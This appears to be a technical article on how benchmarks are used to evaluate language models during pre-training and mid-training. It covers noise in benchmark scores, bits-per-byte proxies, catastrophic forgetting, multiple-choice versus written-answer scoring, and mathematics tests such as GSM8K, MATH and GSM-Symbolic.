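If every model is guessing on a test with four options, they will all score around 25%, and the differences between them will be luck. When models have to write an answer, a model that guesses will score close to zero. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. Few questions are left to tell strong models apart, and some of those may have wrong answer keys.

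The useful range therefore depends on the model. Heineman and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios at the compute budgets of four OLMo 2 models:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
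| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

HellaSwag becomes less useful as models improve. Between the smallest and the largest budget, its signal fell from 0.180 to 0.028, while its noise fell only from 0.005 to 0.003. Minerva MATH is less useful for small models because, although its signal was already large, its noise was 0.250, compared with 0.040 at the largest budget. At the smallest budget, the gap between the best and worst models on MBPP was smaller than one standard deviation of checkpoint noise.

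These ratios are probably higher than a mid-training team would see, because the signal comes from open-weight models trained with similar amounts of compute but different data and designs. Candidate data mixes for a single model usually produce more similar scores, while the checkpoint noise stays the same.

Ettinger and colleagues used two suites for this reason. They ran an easy suite, scored in bits per byte (BPB), in small-scale experiments, and kept the main suite, with its written answers and executed code, for larger models and mid-training.

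### Measuring progress before a model can solve the problems

BPB has no chance level, so it can show progress even in a small model that never solves a problem. Heineman and colleagues compared it with each benchmark's usual score. The ratios below are for models with one billion parameters. Decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking of those larger models.

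| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, BPB | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

With the usual scores, choosing data by GSM8K or Minerva MATH was no better than chance. Using bits per byte (BPB) instead improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the signal-to-noise ratio doubled but the decisions did not improve.

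However, decision accuracy in this study uses the same measure for small and large models. The 90.0% for Minerva MATH therefore shows that BPB in small models predicts BPB in larger ones, but not that the larger model will solve more problems.

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which data collection is better for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data collections, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Whichever measure they used on the small models, they were predicting the accuracy of the models with one billion parameters, averaged over three runs. Their main tests were ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two collections about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same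 compute.

The team then replaced accuracy in the small models with several proxies: the probability of the correct answer, its margin over the most likely wrong answer, its share of the probability given to all the options, and the total probability of all the options. On five of the ten benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability worked better at small scale than accuracy or the proxies that compare right answers with wrong ones. With such proxies, small models using 0.01% of the larger models' compute led to the correct decision more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, MBPP and HumanEval.

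It is surprising that total probability works, because a model can raise it by making wrong answers more likely. It corresponds to what Schaeffer and Koyejo call the format term, which is unrelated to choosing the correct answer. Presumably, data that makes a small model better at predicting this sort of text also tends to make a larger model better at answering the questions. That relationship held for pre-training collections made up mostly of web text, but it could easily fail in mid-training, where exam-style questions in one candidate mix can directly raise the probability of every option.

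The proxies are also relevant to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that scores on some benchmarks rise above chance only in models trained with a lot of compute (recounted by Heineman and colleagues). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing metrics such as accuracy can make steady progress look like a sudden jump (cited by Magnusson and colleagues).

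A benchmark score can stay near zero and then climb steeply even though the model's ability to predict each token improves gradually. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, a single wrong token spoils it, and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. At 80% per token, the whole answer is correct 1% of the time. At 90% this becomes 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 98% it is 67%.

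The results for Minerva MATH fit this explanation, since BPB clearly separated models that exact-match scoring could not distinguish. But a jump can be real even if a smooth measure doesn't show it. A program with one wrong token may be useless, so someone who needs working code will see a sudden improvement. Some jumps may also come from a skill that the test format requires, such as connecting a letter with the option beside it, which a model can learn fairly quickly. The choice of metric explains much of the suddenness, but a model can give the reference solution a high probability without being able to produce a correct solution itself.

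### Allowing for the learning rate

Scores taken during training also depend on the current learning rate. Each step adjusts the weights using a small batch of text, which gives only a rough estimate of the best direction. When the learning rate is high, the weights keep overshooting a good setting. Annealing lowers the learning rate, which makes the steps smaller and lets the weights settle.

Suppose a model has a single weight and its loss is the square of that weight, so the best value is 0. If training at a high learning rate makes the weight jump back and forth between +1 and −1, every checkpoint has a loss of 1, even though the run has found the right region. Lowering the learning rate would reduce the loss quickly, without better data.

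Comparing checkpoints from different points in the learning-rate schedule is misleading. Olmo 3's mathematics average, for example, rose steeply during mid-training, when the data changed and the learning rate fell. A second run with the same schedule but the old data would show how much of the rise came from the new data. Comparing two data mixes at the same point in the schedule largely avoids the problem. Magnusson and colleagues found that unfinished runs were as good a basis for choosing data as finished runs with the same compute. But they used only finished runs to model how loss falls with compute, because accounting for the schedule would have required a more complicated formula.

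One correction is to anneal a copy of the checkpoint briefly before testing it. The anneal should use the same data as the run, because different data would itself affect the results. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute, and Ettinger and colleagues chose this method for their largest model.

In the example with a single weight, averaging +1 and −1 gives 0, the best value, without further training. Real models have billions of weights, so averaging only approximates what annealing would produce. The checkpoints also have to be close together, and preferably from the same data stage.

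Averaging scores across checkpoints gives a steadier estimate of how good the model is at its current learning rate, while averaging the checkpoints' weights estimates how good it would be after annealing. The results can differ. For example, two checkpoints that each have a loss of 1 have an average loss of 1, but a model with their averaged weights can have a loss of 0.

### OpenAI's record of loss on private code

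In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using this kind of measurement to compare models between developers and to inform shared safety standards. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had already used loss on internal code to judge GPT-4.5, partly because public benchmark questions often appear in training data.

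The published figure is log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a tester calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. Like BPB, it needs no written answers and has no chance level, but it divides the total loss by the number of tokens rather than bytes.

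In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

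Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses several reasons for caution. The held-out set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the reported figures may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats, its log-perplexity is 0.90 when the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it cuts it into 900. A switch to longer tokens would therefore make newer models look worse than they are. That could partly explain why log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it would not by itself produce the steep fall in 2026.

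Pre-training loss also leaves out the effects of post-training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other training data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

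Loss on a fixed text is harder to use for choosing mid-training data, because it favours data that resembles the text. A team that doubled the share of code in its mid-training mix would very likely see a lower loss on private code, even if the model had become worse at everything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ruled out loss on a fixed dataset for this reason when they compared data collections from different years. They used accuracy on ten benchmarks instead, which is noisier, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise.

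## General knowledge and everyday reasoning

The general domain covers stored knowledge and general reasoning. Stored knowledge is information a model can supply when the prompt does not contain it, such as the capital of Mongolia. General reasoning means working out an answer from the prompt, using what most people know about objects, people and everyday events. The table gives an invented item for each main type.

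| Benchmarks | Invented item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro, C-Eval, CMMLU | Which organ produces insulin? A. liver B. pancreas C. spleen D. kidney | B |
| ARC-Challenge | A spoon's handle grows hot while its bowl sits in soup. What moved the heat? A. conduction B. evaporation C. reflection D. friction | A |
| HellaSwag | A man pours batter into a hot pan. When bubbles form, he… (four endings) | …flips the pancake. |
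| WinoGrande | Priya lent Anna an umbrella because ___ had forgotten to bring one. (Priya or Anna) | Anna |
| PIQA | Goal: stop a chopping board from sliding. Put a damp cloth under it, or on top of it? | under it |
| BBH | Ann has a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cal a green one. Ann and Ben swap, then Ben and Cal swap. What does Cal have? | the red ball |
| DROP | (After a match report giving field goals of 22, 35 and 41 yards) How much longer was the longest than the shortest? | 19 yards |

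MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and C-Eval and CMMLU use the same format for exam questions in Chinese. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% to about 10%. In WinoGrande, the tester fills the blank in a sentence with each candidate name and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the rest of the sentence. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of puzzles and language tasks for which the model usually writes out its steps. DROP questions require counting, comparison or arithmetic on facts in a passage.

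One way to distinguish knowledge from reasoning is to ask whether a careful reader could answer a question without outside facts. This is possible for the DROP item but not for the insulin item. PIQA and ARC fall in between, because the reader has to know that damp cloth grips or that metal conducts heat. MMLU also contains mathematics problems that nobody could answer from memory alone, so a higher MMLU score may come from better reasoning. Trivia sets such as Jeopardy and Natural Questions, both in the Olmo 3 suite, are closer to tests of stored knowledge alone.

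### Guarding against forgetting

In mid-training, developers use these benchmarks mainly to detect damage to what the model has already learned. Training on mathematics and code changes weights that also store the model's other knowledge, and the loss on the new data doesn't show that a fact has been forgotten unless predicting that data requires the fact. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. According to Tu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers guarded against it by giving their standard pre-training mix 70% of the weight in the training data and new datasets 30%.

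Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 and K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters from the LLM360 project, at several points in training:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | STEM multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Generative question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before mid-training | 23.5 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after mid-training | 59.8 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
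| K2-V2, end of pre-training | 46.1 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| K2-V2, one stage later | 60.1 | 74.9 | 84.2 | 69.4 |
| K2-V2, four stages later | 72.8 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 75.6 |

Olmo 3 passed the check because all three general scores rose while its mathematics score more than doubled. K2-V2 is harder to interpret because its generative score fell by almost eight points in one stage and then mostly recovered, while its multiple-choice scores barely moved. If the model had lost a large body of facts, the multiple-choice scores should have fallen too. A change in how it wrote its answers is more likely to be the cause, but confirming this would require examining the answers.

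Trial runs that each test one data source show more clearly where damage comes from. All rows except the last compare the model before and after a trial on equal parts of web text and the source being tested. The last row compares two trials of equal length, one with reasoning data and one with web text only.

| Data source | Change on the target test | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| TinyMATH: new problems modelled on MATH's training problems | MATH +13.2 | −1.9 |
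| CraneMath: rewritten mathematical web pages | MATH +18.5 | 0.0 |
| CraneCode: rewritten Python code, shorter trial | HumanEval +5.0 | −1.6 |
| CraneCode, longer trial | HumanEval +13.5 | −2.3 |
| Worked reasoning in mathematics, code and puzzles | GSM8K +8.4 | −1.5 |

MMLU has enough questions that sampling error on the difference between two such scores is at most about 0.6 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain these falls. Variation between runs may explain part of them. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that mathematics data tended to lower MMLU scores more when it targeted the mathematics tests more closely, and called this "overcooking". CraneMath fits that account, since it raised the MATH score more than TinyMATH did and didn't lower the MMLU score.

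A stable average can also hide a loss of knowledge. The finished base version of Olmo 3 7B scored 72.5 on generative question answering, almost the same as its predecessor OLMo 2 7B at 72.4. But its score on Jeopardy, which tests trivia recall, was 10.4 points lower at 60.4, while its score on DROP, which tests working with a passage, was 10.0 points higher at 71.5. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight decline in general knowledge to their emphasis on science and technology data. Because the two models were trained separately, the lower Jeopardy score isn't strictly forgetting, but a similar offset could hide forgetting within one run.

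Frequent testing matters because a model may not recover abilities it loses during training. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) describe adapting an existing model to Polish. They added English text to limit forgetting and regularly tested saved checkpoints in both languages. In their experience, falling scores usually indicated a problem with the data, and the decline was rarely reversible.

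### Writing an answer or choosing one

Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 on CoQA with written answers and 95.8 with multiple choice. CoQA supplies the passage, so this gap is not evidence about stored knowledge. The model can also read a passage and write a short answer, as its score of 92.4 on SQuAD shows. Something particular to the CoQA prompt or its scoring must have lowered the written-answer score.

One possible cause is the length of the answers. F1, the measure of word overlap used for CoQA, combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model wrote):

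F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "barn" and the model writes a correct fifteen-word sentence containing that word, recall is 1 and precision is 1/15, so F1 is 0.125. A model that answered every question this way would score 12.5 out of 100. Gemma may not have answered this way, but a score that low is compatible with perfect comprehension.

Ettinger and colleagues made multiple-choice versions of CoQA, SQuAD, DROP, Jeopardy and Natural Questions, and call these versions Gen2MC. They kept each original question and answer and had GPT-4o write the wrong options, using GPT-4.1 where a script could not read GPT-4o's output. They checked 200 sample questions for each set by hand before generating the rest.

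Converting questions to multiple choice makes them easier, because a model may recognise an answer it could not have produced or rule out wrong options that sound implausible. Running the multiple-choice version of CoQA without its passages would show how many questions a model can answer by elimination. This version also separates strong models poorly, since ten of the twelve larger models scored between 92.2 and 96.9.

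The gap between written and multiple-choice scores is harder to interpret on a test of stored knowledge. Gemma 3 27B scored 49.2 on Natural Questions when it wrote its answers and 82.0 when it chose from several options. The written score probably understates what the model can recall, because the lists of accepted answers are incomplete, and the multiple-choice score probably overstates it, because the options act as reminders. A tester could estimate how much each effect contributes to the 33-point gap by reading a sample of the written answers that the scoring script marked wrong.

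### What OLMES fixes

Even when two teams use multiple choice, their scores may not be comparable. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2 on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 78.6 in Meta's own documentation, although the model was given 25 solved examples in both tests. The leaderboard ranked full answers by probability, while Meta had the model choose a letter. Llama 3 8B led the older Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11.0 in Meta's figures.

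OLMES is an open standard that removes such differences for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. It fixes:

- the questions, with a set sample of 1,000 for most benchmarks that have more than 1,500
- the exact wording of the prompt, down to the space before each option letter
- five hand-picked solved examples per benchmark, whose right answers are spread across the letters
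- the correction for answer length or rarity when ranking full answers
- the choice between formats: the tester runs both, and the higher score counts

The correction for rarity applies to ARC-Challenge and two other benchmarks whose right answers are often unusual phrases. It divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 2% after the question and 1% after "Answer:" alone, and gives "whirlpool bath" 0.5% and 0.01%. "Bathtub" has the higher raw probability, but the question makes it only twice as likely and makes "whirlpool bath" fifty times as likely, so the corrected ranking puts "whirlpool bath" first.

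Gu and colleagues run both formats because neither suits every model. In one training run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens when the model had to choose a letter, while its scores from ranking full answers were already improving. Ranking full answers works less well for strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0 on ARC-Challenge that way and 93.7 by choosing a letter. Ranking scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

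Taking the higher of the two formats' scores is fair to both weak and strong models, but it can mislead a developer tracking one model over time. If the better format changes between two checkpoints, part of the gain may come from learning to answer by letter. Mid-training data can teach this skill. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions, and in a trial, a model trained with this data scored about three points higher on MMLU than one trained with web text only. That gain may reflect both new knowledge and practice with the format. Plotting each format's scores separately would help to distinguish the two.

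### Keeping or replacing the old tests

Most of these benchmarks are several years old, and scores exist for many earlier models. Comparing the probabilities of a few options also takes little compute, so a developer can quickly check whether a new checkpoint's scores are unusual. Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. Among models near that score, the ranking depends partly on which ones happen to choose the answers wrongly marked as correct.

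Ettinger and colleagues compared larger base models, and their results show which tests still distinguish between them. They updated the comparison with a K2-V2 checkpoint from January 2026. The ranges below cover eleven models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and exclude Gaperon 24B, which came last on all eight tests and would widen every range.

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
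|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.5 | 88.4 | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande | 87.5 | 91.7 | 4.2 |
| ARC, multiple choice | 90.7 | 97.3 | 6.6 |
| PIQA, multiple choice | 79.0 | 93.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 62.2 | 22.6 |
| MMLU, STEM subjects | 57.8 | 82.8 | 25.0 |
| BBH | 58.8 | 85.0 | 26.2 |
| DROP, multiple choice | 56.5 | 90.1 | 33.6 |

Scores on MMLU's STEM subjects, MMLU-Pro, BBH and DROP still vary widely among these models, and Ettinger and colleagues kept MMLU-Pro and BBH as held-out tests. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC now do little to distinguish strong models. They can still reveal damage, because a model whose HellaSwag score falls from its usual 86 to 80 has clearly lost some ability. Most of the models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones have probably closed some of the remaining gaps.

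Some developers have moved to private tests. Microsoft AI's June 2026 report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes nearly 40 internal benchmarks that measure how well a base model predicts held-out text. The general knowledge benchmarks include online discussions kept out of the training data and hard trivia questions commissioned from outside suppliers. Microsoft AI prefers this method because it takes little compute, depends less on prompt format and avoids leaked questions. General knowledge has a weight of 10% in the combined score that guides pre-training decisions, compared with 50% for coding.

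Microsoft AI also compared six base models on four of its private tests, which outsiders cannot inspect or repeat. On question answering, the models ranged from 0.463 bits per byte for Gemma 4 31B to 0.434 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The six models ranked in the same order on question answering, science, mathematics and code, so the question-answering test added nothing to the ranking for this group.

Neither the old public tests nor these private ones measure open-ended work, such as researching a question and writing a sound report on it. This matters less for detecting forgetting than for judging a finished assistant, because a base model could not do such work reliably. A developer can keep HellaSwag and ARC as low-compute checks for forgetting, use MMLU and DROP to compare candidate mixes, and track a trivia set separately so that gains in reading comprehension do not hide a loss of factual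 knowledge.

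## Mathematics

Tu and colleagues list only two benchmarks for mathematics, GSM8K and MATH. In both, the model writes out a solution and a script checks the final answer.

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems at primary-school level. In an invented example, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 47 rolls, and the model must work out how many are left. The answer, 25, takes only basic arithmetic, but the model has to choose the right operations and their order. MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems from school competitions, in seven subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. A typical problem might be to count the divisors of 360 that are multiples of 6 (there are 12). Many developers use MATH-500, a sample of 500 of the test problems.

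GSM8K answers are plain numbers, so a script can take the last number the model writes. MATH answers can also be fractions, roots or whole expressions. By convention, the model writes them inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the answer. The script then has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which compares mid-training methods, uses Math-Verify for this, a program that parses mathematical expressions before comparing them. Microsoft AI warns that small differences in formatting between data sources can affect how a model handles such conventions. A data source whose solutions put answers in \boxed{} could therefore raise a model's MATH score without teaching it any mathematics.

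Limits on solution length can lower a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues allow 512 tokens for a GSM8K solution and 1,024 for a MATH solution. In *PRISM* (2026), three models wrote reasoning of roughly 1,050 to 2,250 tokens after mid-training. A model that reasons at that length could run out of tokens under either limit before reaching its answer.

### Changing the names and numbers

A model can answer a GSM8K question correctly because it has seen that question before. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested for this by turning 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions to keep the questions sensible, such as that a baker cannot sell more rolls than there are. They then generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions that can be solved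 by the same methods as the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing only the names affected scores slightly, and changing the numbers affected them more. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into training data, which is plausible. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so the 21 results are not independent. If those questions were slightly easier than their variants, most models would show the same gap. The researchers limited this risk by keeping the new numbers close to the original ranges.

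GSM-Symbolic treats the spread in a model's scores across 50 test sets of 100 questions each as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But if a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on each set would have a standard error of 4 points and its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18, so the spread is weak evidence of anything beyond an ordinary error rate.

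In a second, more revealing test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65%, and showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark didn't generally restore them. These models date from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The failure is easy to explain if school problems rarely contain a number that the solver should ignore.

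GSM-Symbolic can also separate base models that look equal on GSM8K, as these results from Ettinger and colleagues show:

| Base model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.3 | 61.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 80.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.1 | 56.2 |

New numbers alone do not explain the drop of 17 to 25 points, because the GSM-Symbolic score averages three subsets, which probably include the harder versions with extra clauses. But all four models were given the same tests, and the 8.4-point difference between Llama and Qwen is hard to reconcile with their almost identical GSM8K scores.

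### The largest gains of any domain

Olmo 3 7B's mathematics average rose by 36.3 points during 100 billion tokens of mid-training, three times the rise in its coding average. Ettinger and colleagues also tested other open models before and after comparable late stages of training, and mathematics scores rose most in every case.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Change in mathematics | Change in code | Change in STEM multiple choice |
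|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 12.7 | 41.7 | +29.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Marin 8B | 11.2 | 40.5 | +29.3 | +12.8 | +7.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 19.2 | 29.3 | +10.1 | +9.1 | +5.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 23.5 | 59.8 | +36.3 | +12.1 | +3.2 |
| Marin 32B | 25.8 | 49.3 | +23.5 | +16.9 | +5.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 48.4 | 69.7 | +21.3 | +9.9 | +3.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | 46.1 | 72.8 | +26.7 | +2.9 | +0.1 |

Mathematics scores rise during mid-training mainly because the data changes. Mathematical web pages and scientific papers in LaTeX made up about 3.4% of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens, while synthetic mathematics alone made up 19% of its mid-training tokens. The model's mathematics average was 27.5 after a trial run of 100 billion tokens without mathematics, code or worked reasoning, and 57.3 with the final mix. Both runs included annealing, so the lower learning rate cannot explain the 30-point difference.

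The scoring method also magnifies progress. One wrong step can make a whole solution wrong, so a modest gain in accuracy per step can raise the score steeply. A multiple-choice score would rise less steeply, because it starts at chance and the model doesn't have to write out every step correctly.

### New ability, familiar questions or better elicitation

A gain this large could mean that the model has learned new mathematics. It could also mean that the model has become familiar with the style of the test questions. Some familiarity is likely, because developers wrote part of the data to resemble GSM8K and MATH. Or mid-training could have improved elicitation, so that the model now uses methods it already knew, for example by writing out its steps and finishing with a clear answer. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results on further tests.

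If the model had only memorised answers, its GSM-Symbolic score would hardly change. Ettinger and colleagues don't give separate GSM-Symbolic scores for Olmo 3 7B before and after mid-training, but their other figures imply a clear rise. Their mathematics average combines MATH, GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Given that average and the MATH score, which rose from 12.2 to 41.4, the other two tests must together have averaged about 29 before mid-training and 69 after it. All 24 base models in the two main comparisons scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. If Olmo 3 7B also did so before mid-training, its GSM-Symbolic score was below 30 at that point. Afterwards it was at least 38, even if the model had a perfect score on GSM8K, and probably well above 50.

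This rules out memorised answers as the whole explanation, but not familiarity with the style, because a question with new numbers keeps its wording. A test in another style is more informative. Ettinger and colleagues held out DeepMind Math, a set of machine-generated school exercises, until development was over. Olmo 3 7B scored 23.7 on it and Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.1, although Olmo 3 led by 54.7 to 36.9 on the main mathematics average. That suggests Olmo 3's advantage is partly specific to the kinds of problem in the main suite. But DeepMind Math is not a neutral measure of general mathematical ability either, since Gaperon 8B scored 34.1 on it despite a main average of 16.9.

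To test the elicitation explanation, a developer can fine-tune every checkpoint briefly on the same supervised data and compare the results. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, did this at several points in training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 35.83% on MATH-500, and the one from the end of mid-training scored 74.12%. If mid-training had taught only the answer format, fine-tuning should have removed most of that gap. The comparison is not quite fair, as the report acknowledges, because the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the others twice. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also rose from 29.57% to 72.64%, so fine-tuning did not bring the earlier checkpoint to the same level of instruction following, and some of the gap in mathematics may still come from elicitation.

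Pass@k for a large k offers a more direct test. Suppose a checkpoint has a 5% chance per attempt on 40 of 100 problems and no chance on the rest. Mid-training could make it more reliable on the same 40 problems, or it could bring new problems within reach:

| Hypothetical checkpoint | Problems it can solve | Chance per attempt on those | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 40 | 5% | 2% | 38% |
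| After, more reliable | 40 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| After, new problems within reach | 80 | 25% | 20% | 80% |

Pass@1 is the same in both outcomes, but pass@64 differs. Pass@64 can still mislead, because a model may guess the right answer by luck in 64 attempts, and a problem with a one-in-10,000 chance of success will look unsolvable.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the nearest published result. Mid-training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on GSM8K problems with up to 64 different solutions each raised pass@64 on MATH-500 only from 87.76% to 88.94%, about six more problems out of 500. The model could already solve most of the test within 64 attempts, which fits the elicitation explanation. But it was already a finished model, and the mid-training used a narrow set of problems, so the result may not apply to a base model trained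 on billions of tokens of new mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues stop at k = 16, so their results don't settle the question.

Part of Olmo 3 7B's earlier gain on word problems probably came from the way the model wrote its answers. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the model's context in the next training stage, its average score on the two word-problem tests fell from 69 to about 62, while its MATH score fell by only 1.6 points. Two thirds of the training tokens in that stage still came from the mid-training mix. A model is unlikely to lose that much school arithmetic while keeping nearly all of its competition mathematics.

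### A score of zero

The chat-marker trial by Ettinger and colleagues shows that a mathematics score can be a poor measure of mathematical ability. The trial used training data from Tulu 3 SFT, a collection of example conversations. The chat markers were special tokens that the model had never seen in pre-training, so it had to learn them from scratch.

| Format of the training conversations | GSM8K | CruxEval |
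|---|---|---|
| No chat layout or special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat layout with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |
| Same layout in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |

A score of zero is suspicious, because even a model that solved only one problem in a hundred would get about 13 of the 1,319 right. The third row shows that the special tokens are the cause, since it keeps the same layout and removes only them. The remaining gap of 3.4 points could easily be variation between runs.

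If a model inserts markers into its answers, a developer can read a few answers, remove the markers and score the saved text again. Measuring bits per byte (BPB) on the reference solutions would also help, since the model writes nothing and cannot insert a marker. Ettinger and colleagues removed both the markers and the chat layout, and separated messages with blank lines instead.

Less extreme evaluation failures are easier to miss. Seed 36B scored 26.9 on GSM8K and 8.7 on MATH, among the lowest results for larger base models. Yet it came first in coding and on BBH, and its 31.3 on DeepMind Math was slightly better than Gemma 3 27B's 30.4. Its low mathematics average very likely reflects a problem with the prompt or the scoring. Without the other results, a developer might have concluded that the model needed more mathematics data.

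### Choosing tests for an unfinished model

A test that works well for finished models can be useless for a base model. Ettinger and colleagues leave GSM8K out of their suite for finished models, and even MATH no longer separates the best models they compare, four of which scored between 94.5 and 96.7. They therefore add harder tests, including AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. On AIME 2025, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1, but the finished OLMo 2 32B scored 0.9 and Apertus 70B scored 0.1. A small base checkpoint would probably also score close to zero, whatever its data mix.

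GSM8K still works well for many base models. Scores ranged from 30.0 to 84.5 among the twelve smaller base models that Ettinger and colleagues compared. Because GSM8K has 1,319 questions, its standard error is 1.2 points at 75% accuracy, compared with 9 points for 30 AIME problems at 50%. MATH is the better choice once GSM8K scores approach the ceiling. Very small models have to be measured by bits per byte (BPB) on written solutions instead.

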